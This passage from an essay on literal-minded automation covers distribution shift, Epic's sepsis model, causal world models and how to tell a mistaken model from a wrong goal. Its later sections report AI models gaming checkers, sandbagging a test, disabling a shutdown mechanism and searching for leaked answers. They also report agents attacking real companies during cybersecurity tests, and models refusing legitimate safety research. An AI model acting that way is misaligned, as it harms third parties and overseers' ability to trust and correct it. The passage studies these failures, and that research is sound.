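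Stopping can also do harm by blocking the road. Before the San Francisco crash, Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that held up traffic, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to design its cars to move off quickly after a collision.

The case for caution is strongest when the car has already stopped after hitting something, because waiting causes a few minutes of congestion, while moving can crush somebody. Koopman recommends that the car not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. The January incident in Austin shows a limit to relying on remote staff. The car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. If the car had stayed until the bus retracted its stop arms, the mistake would not have mattered.

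Companies can also keep a machine away from situations it handles badly. Waymo's interim remedy for the floods was to stop driving when and where faster roads were likely to be flooded, and its remedy for closed lanes was to stop driving on freeways. Both measures shrink the service but don't require the car to recognise the hazard. They work only for hazards that people can locate in advance. Waymo's other recall in November 2026 concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police officers' hand signals, which an officer may give on any street. The company was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

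## When a learned system leaves the conditions it was trained in

Uber's engineers wrote the rule that a cyclist in a traffic lane will ride along it, so investigators could find the rule after the Tempe crash. Many newer systems contain few such rules. Instead, a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs match a collection of examples, and the regularities those numbers capture become part of the internal model. Such a system relies on the environment assumption that the world it works in resembles its examples. When this assumption fails, engineers call the problem distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

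### Three forms of shift

Suppose a system uses a patient's signs, X, to predict whether the patient is ill, Y. Its training data follow a probability distribution over combinations of signs and illness, which a statistician can factor in two ways:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A hospital admits older patients, but the risk at each age is unchanged |
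| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | An illness becomes rarer, but ill patients look as they did before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Sometimes P(X) | A new virus appears, and a cough no longer indicates the same illness |

The forms overlap. When an illness becomes rarer, each sign is weaker evidence for it, so label shift also changes P(Y given X).

Label shift can ruin an alarm without any change in the test behind it. Take a test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy ones. If *r* is the share of patients who are ill, then

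share of alarms that are right = 0.9*r* / (0.9*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*))

A test gives the right answer for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. In a ward of 1,000 patients where 20% are ill, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. In a second ward of the same size where 2% are ill, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% are right. A system that learned in the first ward to label each alarm "69% likely" will do the same in the second. Someone who monitors only the test's overall accuracy will not notice the change, because it is 90% in both wards.

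The illness rate in the second ward can be calculated from the share of patients the test flags, which is 26% in the first ward and 11.6% in the second. But the calculation assumes that ill and healthy patients are each as likely to be flagged as before, and there is no way to check that from the number of alarms alone.

### What a low training error guarantees

A system can make no errors on its training data and be wrong every time elsewhere. Suppose one hospital puts red wristbands on patients with allergies and blue ones on everybody else, and a program learns to identify patients with allergies by wristband colour. A second hospital reverses the colours. If half the patients in each hospital have allergies, the mix of colours is the same in both, but the program's error rate goes from 0 to 100%.

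Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, set out the standard result on how far error can rise. In outline, for a system that chooses between two answers,

error in use ≤ error on training-type data + difference between the inputs + difference between the right answers

The second term on the right measures covariate shift. The third is the average gap between the right answers in training and in use for the same input. For the wristbands, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, so the bound correctly allows an error rate of 100%. A low training error therefore limits the error in use only when the other two terms are small, and nothing in the training data can establish that they are.

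Chen and Xia point out that the third term can take any value if some inputs in use never occur in the training distribution, because that distribution has no right answer for them. They avoid this problem by pairing each training input with similar inputs from the new setting and comparing the answers within each pair. Their bound also requires that the system's output not change too sharply between similar inputs. The method can measure concept shift, but it needs correct answers from the new setting. A machine that receives only inputs can at best detect that they have changed, as methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs do.

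### Why confidence stays high

People tend to become less sure of themselves in strange surroundings. A learned system need not, because it calculates its confidence from the same numbers that produce its answer. Suppose a program has learned to estimate the chance of an infection from body temperature:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (temperature − 38.5)))

The formula gives 88% at 39.5°C and 99.9998% at 45°C, a reading that almost certainly comes from a faulty thermometer. The program's confidence is highest where it had no examples, because the formula extends the trend in the data indefinitely.

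The trend may also be an accident of the data. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" for rules that work on the usual tests but fail in other conditions. A classic case is an image classifier that misses a cow on a beach because the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. A year earlier, Tom McCoy and colleagues had found that language systems often judged whether one sentence followed from another by checking whether the two shared words. (When a system picks up an accidental goal in this way, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.)

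A related problem is underspecification, in which several different rules fit the training data equally well. If every patient with an infection in the data has both a fever and an order for antibiotics, a program can score perfectly by using either one. Which rule it learns may depend on the arbitrary random numbers used at the start of training. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained copies of the same system that differed only in those numbers. The copies did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on harder ones, such as eye scans from a type of camera that had not appeared in training. We can't tell from an ordinary test which rule a copy has learned, because the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

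### Shortcuts in current language models

Today's language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a subject it doesn't cover, but they still take shortcuts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that language models doing arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols fell back on the symbols' usual associations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), leading models reached correct answers to science questions by invalid methods that bypassed the reasoning being tested. When researchers blocked those methods, the models' accuracy fell by varying amounts.

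One shortcut became famous in February 2026, when a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Walking is usually the better choice for short distances, so the advice would suit almost any other errand that close.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Model Says Walk* that the correct answer "drive" is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that always recommends driving would also give it. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. In the first question of each pair, an unstated constraint rules out the obvious choice. The second has a small edit that removes the constraint, such as replacing a couch that somebody has to move with a lamp. A model that takes the constraint into account should change its answer. Ten models answered each question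 seven times, and human raters judged the same pairs.

| | Chose the cautious option when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint was gone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the first column alone. When both columns count, it ranks fourth of the ten, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro does better than the human raters. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which most raters agreed.

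They also tested seven models whose internal probabilities are public, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 km. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model's answer had reflected the need to bring the car, distance should have made no difference to the car wash answer. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way on both trips. The models favoured driving more for the car wash at every distance, but in six of the seven the difference was too small to change the answer at short range. The seventh answered correctly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

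These models date from early 2026 or before, and their successors may well score higher, but the method should remain useful after the scores are out of date. A prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a conventional set of such questions did not improve its performance on the pairs, so it apparently made the model more cautious without making it better at noticing constraints.

### Forecasting heat that has never happened

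Weather forecasting is a cleaner test of whether a learned system can go beyond its data. AI forecasting models learn from a few decades of past weather, while physics-based models solve equations that still apply when the weather breaks records. In a global study earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that three leading AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind compared with the best physics-based forecast, with larger errors when records were broken by wider margins. They concluded that AI models were structurally limited in unprecedented conditions.

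Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The three AI models each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize the average squared error. The best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 37°C or 41°C. The best forecast is then 39°C. If researchers look only at the days when the record was broken, that forecast will always seem two degrees too cool, even though no better forecast was possible.

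A fairer test uses models that produce a set of possible forecasts, because these can assign a probability to a record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two such AI models with the leading European physics-based system on temperatures over land in 2022. For 39–45% of the heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, the actual temperature was higher than every physics-based forecast. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the AI models. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for record heat scored 24% better than the physics-based system's on a standard measure of error. Statistically correcting the physics-based forecasts closed only part of that gap.

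Wessel and colleagues identified records by comparison with 1979 to 2017, so some of the 2022 records may have had precedents in later training data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) used 1979 to 2021, which covers the last training year of all four AI models they tested. The AI models still did better than the physics-based system on heat and cold at almost every forecast range. For heat, their lead widened as the margin over the old record grew, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their lead shrank for larger records and longer forecasts.

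These results show that a learned system need not fail as soon as it meets conditions outside its training data. But record heat is a fairly mild shift. The physics of the atmosphere is the same on a record day, so mostly the inputs change. Even those may not be new to the system, since a temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid. A hospital in a pandemic faces a harder problem, because the relation between signs and illness can change too.

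### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the program's accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, and guessing would give 0.5.

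Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The program raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

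Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to the training data. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and only the cases they did recognise. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because it used a different definition of sepsis and its onset.

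*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a later Michigan study that suggests the program relied on a shortcut. Its accuracy was 87% with predictions from the whole hospital stay, but fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, suspected that some of the program's data reflected clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so a test order is a good sign of sepsis in old records, but it is much less useful in a system meant to alert doctors who are not yet worried.

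The pandemic then changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the program's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

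Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the program had become less accurate, and this rise doesn't prove that it had. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the patients who remained were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been right. Even a correct alert could mislead, because hospitals had mostly designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and these patients had a virus. The program could not distinguish a ward of septic patients from a ward of people with a new disease that resembled sepsis. The nurses noticed that something had changed, and the hospital acted on their reports.

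Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same systems. When the alarm was set to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7–14% with the old version.

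The new version is clearly better, but its performance still depends heavily on the hospital. To catch 60% of cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that borrowed Emory's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. Label shift alone can't explain the differences in AUC, because AUC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't and stays the same if only the proportion of the two changes. The patients' data must also have differed in other ways from one hospital to another. In an earlier study of nine hospitals, the old version did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

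The second version also has a modest safeguard against acting on too little information. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because it found them unreliable. The drawback is that 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan met the criteria before the program could produce a usable score.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one. A warning system with a poor AUC can still be useful. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

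### What an agent must learn to cope with shifts

Retraining at each hospital deals with one shift at a time. To cope with many shifts without retraining, a system would need to have learned something more general. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

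A causal model records what causes what, and how strongly. It predicts what happens when somebody intervenes, which a list of correlations can't do. For example, sepsis often causes fever, so the two usually appear together in patient records. If a ward starts giving every patient a drug that lowers fever, the fevers disappear but the sepsis doesn't. A program that uses only the correlation will count fewer septic patients, while one that models the direction of cause will stop relying on temperature. Richens and Everitt note that records of the two together, however numerous, generally can't show which causes which. Learning the direction requires further assumptions or data from a setting where something has changed.

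The proof treats the agent's decisions as measurements. Suppose a doctor cannot examine her patients and treats everyone in a ward if more than half are likely to be ill. An observer wants to know what she believes about a virus. He tells her that everyone in the ward has been exposed, and she treats them. He then describes wards in which a growing share of patients, *q*, have received a complete cure. If she believes the virus makes a proportion *v* of exposed people ill, she expects a share (1 − *q*) × *v* of the ward to be ill. If she stops treating when *q* passes 37.5%, then (1 − 0.375) × *v* = 0.5, so *v* = 0.8. The observer can infer that she believes the virus makes 80% of exposed people ill. Richens and Everitt show that an observer who asks enough questions of this kind can recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's success.

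The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The shifts must include changes to every relevant variable in the environment, and random mixtures of those changes.
- Some shifts must change which decision is best, since otherwise one fixed habit would always work.
- The agent's decision must not alter the environment that determines its success. A diagnosis meets this condition, but a robot moving objects does not.
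- The result holds for "almost all" environments. It can fail in finely balanced cases where a variable has no effect on the average outcome.

If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible, an observer can still recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can make good decisions under such shifts. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since removed the third assumption, so the result now covers agents that act on their surroundings.

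The theorem doesn't show that any existing system is robust in this sense. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of shift may have learned only part of the causal structure, and good results on familiar data imply even less. The theorem also doesn't show how the knowledge is stored. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that "world model" suggests a distinct part that the agent consults when deciding. The proof establishes only that an outsider could reconstruct such a model from the agent's behaviour. This criticism of the title is fair, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how the agent will act.

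The most important limit for literal-minded automation is that the agent in the theorem learns directly which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt chose this setting because it is easier, and an agent needs everything in the harder case that it needs in the easier one. But according to the post, real agents have to discover changes through their own sensors. The doctor in the example knew which ward she was in because the observer told her. If she had known just as much about the virus but had an out-of-date report on the ward, she would have treated patients who had already been cured.

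## How a mistaken model differs from a mistaken goal

A doctor who treats patients who have already recovered may have an out-of-date report on the ward. Or her clinic may pay her for every dose, so that she doesn't mind who is ill. An onlooker sees the same act either way, but a current report would stop only the doctor who wants her patients to get well. Machines raise the same problem. When one does harm, its internal model may be false or its goal may be wrong, and fixing one fault may leave the other untouched. (Wiener used "literal-minded" mainly for wrong goals, Woods for false models.)

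A system's goal here is whatever its actions would tend to bring about if its internal model were true. The goal is right if the people responsible for the system wanted that outcome.

### Four combinations

| | Right goal | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Right internal model** | Claude Opus 4.5 completes its tasks without taking shortcuts | Claude Sonnet 3.7 finds an article missing and invents a summary of it |
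| **Wrong internal model** | Claude Opus 4.6 apparently takes a request about safety research for a trick, and refuses | Coding agents hunt for a leaked answer that isn't there |

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of its tasks and never used an exploit, a shortcut that earns the score without doing the work. A system with the right goal should avoid exploits, but avoiding them on one benchmark doesn't prove that a system's goal is right everywhere.

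Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude 4.5 models tended to refuse help with certain safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. These refusals looked sinister at first. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating such behaviour, describes how Anthropic looked into similar cases with Claude Opus 4.6. The model may have mistaken the requests for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick an AI into misbehaving, and refusing would have been right if they had been jailbreaks.

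The invented summary comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). Claude Sonnet 3.7 had several tasks to complete and found that the file for one of them was empty. It read the program that would check its work, saw that the program tested only the format, and made up a summary in that format. Its conclusions about the file and the checker were correct.

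In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every trace of the official fix before asking AI agents to make difficult repairs to large open-source programs. Nearly all the AI models tested looked for the fix anyway. Their goal was mistaken because they were supposed to work out the repair themselves, and their model of the situation was seemingly mistaken too, because there was no fix to copy. The evidence for a mistaken model is weaker, since some agents treated a leaked fix as only a possibility, and a quick search can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to succeed.

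### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. The invented summary qualifies, and so does Wiener's bottle factory, which met its production target and bankrupted its owner. The stated objective leaves out something people care about, a fault that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. The report cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the systems more accurate.

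In goal misgeneralisation the stated objective can be faultless. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the far end of the course. The agent may learn to go to the far end. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a definition with two parts:

- In training conditions, the agent does as well as possible by the training objective.
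- In new conditions, it does as well as possible by some other objective, and very badly by the training objective.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that games its specification scores well on the stated objective, while one whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly. A system can have both faults if its designers state the objective badly and it then learns a goal that differs from the stated one.

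Researchers usually contrast goal misgeneralisation with a loss of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that got stuck near the top of the map when its view of its surroundings was turned upside down. Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures risk only accidents due to incompetence, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Literal-minded automation doesn't fit this contrast well, because it can be highly competent. The Hakuto-R lander, for example, had the right goal and carried out its landing procedure almost perfectly, but did so 5 km above the Moon's surface.

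### Deleting the files

An AI agent is clearing a company's storage and comes to a folder of old files. Deleting them is worth +10 if they are scrap and −1,000 if somebody is using them, and leaving them alone is worth 0. If the agent puts the probability that they are scrap at *p*, then

expected value of deleting = 10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)

The expected value is above zero only when *p* is greater than 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. At 99.9% it is +8.99, so an agent with the right goal deletes the files. If the files were in use, the agent has done 1,000 points of damage.

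That isn't necessarily reckless. If the agent's confidence is accurate, 1,000 such decisions will delete 999 scrap folders and one that somebody needed, for a net gain of 8,990. But if only 90% of the folders it is 99.9% sure about are really scrap, the same 1,000 deletions produce a net loss of 91,000, even though the agent's goal hasn't changed.

Another agent earns +10 for every deletion, whatever the files were. Its estimate of *p* makes no difference to what it does.

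| Probability of scrap, in the agent's model | Agent with the right goal | Agent rewarded for any deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | +8.99, deletes | +10, deletes |
| 50% | −495, keeps | +10, deletes |
| 0% | −1,000, keeps | +10, deletes |

An investigator who has only one deletion to go on, made at 99.9%, can't tell which agent did it.

### The correction test

The investigator can tell a mistaken model from a mistaken goal with the correction test, in which she corrects the agent's belief, changes nothing else, and watches whether its behaviour changes. If she shows it a log proving that somebody opened the files this morning, an agent with the right goal keeps them, and an agent with the wrong goal still deletes them. Replacing a false value with a true one also identifies a model mismatch, but here she does it to find out what the agent is trying to do.

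*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a method in which researchers reset an agent to an earlier state, change one thing and run it again. Investigators now use a similar method on language models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* separates "misalignment", where a system knew that it was violating the user's intent, from a "mistake", where it did harm without realising. In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make a weaker AI better at mathematics in general, but it often wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and they attributed the behaviour to poor judgement.

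Another case with the same model led to the opposite conclusion. Kimi had to add an automatic error check to some software and save its work, but existing errors in the code blocked the save. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. When the researchers asked it what somebody else should do in that position, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it apparently wasn't confused about the task. It also used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors. The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding work, though they found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove.

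One limit of the test is that it can miss a goal that is only somewhat wrong. Suppose an agent counts the loss of a working file as −100 instead of −1,000, and so deletes whenever it is more than about 91% sure that deleting is safe. It behaves correctly at 50% and at 99.9%, and only a test between 91% and 99% would expose the error. The investigator therefore has to vary the agent's belief in small steps, as the observer varied the share of cured patients to learn what the doctor believed.

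The correction also has to reach the agent's internal model, and a system can receive a log and ignore it. A correction may also do more than change a belief. In one experiment, AI models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that was going to shut them down, but stopped doing so when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. They may have misunderstood what the experimenters wanted. The firmer instruction might also have outweighed a tendency to finish the task, which the models would still have.

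The result depends on which belief the investigator corrects. If Gui's agents had known that no leaked answer existed, they would have had no reason to search for one and might have looked reformed. A better test of their goal would be to leave an answer where they could find it and see whether they took it.

Economists have long known that, even in principle, a person's choices alone don't reveal both what she wants and what she believes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve. This worked because the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, but an AI system's goal is in doubt. Watching how an agent's behaviour changes across environments can reveal more about its goals and beliefs, but only if we assume that it chooses sensibly given its beliefs.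 *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that without some assumption of that kind, even observing an agent in many tasks may not reveal what it wants.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, so the objective was correct. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

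The agents did collect some coins on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent got stuck or died less often.

A test by Langosco and colleagues counts against the explanation that the agent was seeking the coin and mistakenly expected it to be beside the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. An agent looking for a coin beside the wall should have stopped there. The "critic", the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned something different. It gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

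Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Without those levels, the agent had no way to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" in its training data.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had even clearer evidence of its mistake. It had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated penalties, which were among its inputs. This is suggestive but incomplete as a correction test, because the agent may never have learned to use the penalty information, in which case nothing corrected its internal model.

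### Specification gaming in current models

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that leading models gamed 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but more than 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that the models showed awareness that users did not intend this behaviour. If so, telling them what users wanted would not have corrected any mistaken belief.

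Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent can protect its rating by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least.

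They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check. Gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with coding, perhaps because much of the training consists of coding problems. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from shortcuts that training had rewarded directly.

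Those are mostly models from 2025, and rates vary widely between systems and tests. Exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 games, found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. A single rate is therefore weak evidence of a model's goals in general.

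Gui's November 2026 results cover newer systems. He ran eight models three times on each of 20 tasks, and at least one model searched for the answer on 18 of them, mostly the harder ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which he ran for comparison, made only one such search, which he considers ordinary engineering. He did not test OpenAI's models. According to Willison (2026), one of those broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the test's answers. It seems to have pursued a wrong goal with a largely accurate model of the world.

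### Is a wrong goal only another false belief?

Shah and colleagues gave a language model called Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for their values before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after being told that 6 was 6, it answered 8. They describe this as a misgeneralised goal of asking at least one question, but one could equally say that Gopher falsely believed every sum contains an unknown.

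The objection applies widely, because much of what a modern AI system pursues depends on what it believes people want. DeepSeek R1 sometimes deliberately did badly on a mathematics test. Often, it had interpreted a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to underperform. On this view, its goal was to follow instructions, and it made a factual mistake about what the instructions were.

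If a system misbehaves because of a mistaken belief, correcting the belief should end the behaviour, and researchers can test this. Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors explicitly told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. Gaming fell for every model but one, which already had a low rate. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but by less in the programming settings. The fall includes any cases where the instruction cleared up a misunderstanding, as well as cases where the model had not misunderstood but the instruction still changed its behaviour. The gaming that remained is hard to explain as ignorance of what people wanted.

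The two faults also need different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving an agent's model of the world should reduce failures of capability, but can make a wrong goal more harmful because the agent plans better towards it. For the company with the overconfident agent, a perfectly accurate way of recognising scrap would turn a loss of 91,000 points per thousand folders into a gain of 9,000. It would not help the company whose agent earns points for any deletion, and that agent would find more to delete if it had a better map of the storage system.

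Friedl and colleagues show that a wrong goal doesn't require a false belief. They imagine an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes during training. The AI can score perfectly in training by saying either what is true or what the engineer would say. If it learned to match the engineer, it will later call code correct when the engineer would miss a subtle bug, even if its own model of the code includes that bug. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that accepts any agent with perfect training performance may produce an agent that matches the engineer. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will learn to do so.

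The proof assumes that an agent's beliefs are cleanly separate from its goal, so it shows that the distinction makes sense but not that real systems have two separate parts. In CoinRun, the critic and the controller had learned different things, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that language models may not have coherent motives. But the correction test needs only a pattern in how behaviour varies with the facts, and Shah and colleagues likewise define goals without requiring a system to represent them internally.

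The objection is most persuasive when a goal distorts belief. Suppose training rewarded an agent for deleting files, and it came to read ambiguous logs as signs that files were scrap. It might then be 99.9% sure because of its goal. It would still pass the correction test, because it would stop when it saw proof that the files were in use, but it would need much stronger proof than an impartial agent. Anthropic reported this kind of biased reasoning after its own models attacked real companies in 2026. An investigator can look for it by measuring how much evidence the agent needs before it stops, and comparing that with how strongly the same evidence sways a system that isn't trying to delete files.

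## The AI agents that took the live internet for a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. It had started looking after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs.

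Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The model did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Anthropic's prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Neither company noticed at the time, nor did the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July.

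A fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026.

| Model | What it reached | What it took this for | How the run ended |
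|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | A third party's computer | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | A real company taking part in the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software registry and a security company's database | A simulation | The session timed out |
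| Internal research model | Another company's application | A simulation, until near the end | It stopped by itself |

Opus 4.7 did the most damage. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it read users' chat histories and apparently deleted somebody's account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the registry from which most Python software is installed. It was available for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that inspect new packages, but one of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

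### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as people intend. The prompt had ruled out internet access, so the models had, "arguably reasonably", assumed that whatever they found was part of the simulation. On this reading, the incidents were nearly perfect examples of literal-minded automation, because attacking every machine is correct in a sealed exercise, but the models were on the live internet. NORAD's computers made the reverse mistake in 1979, when they treated a simulated Soviet attack as real.

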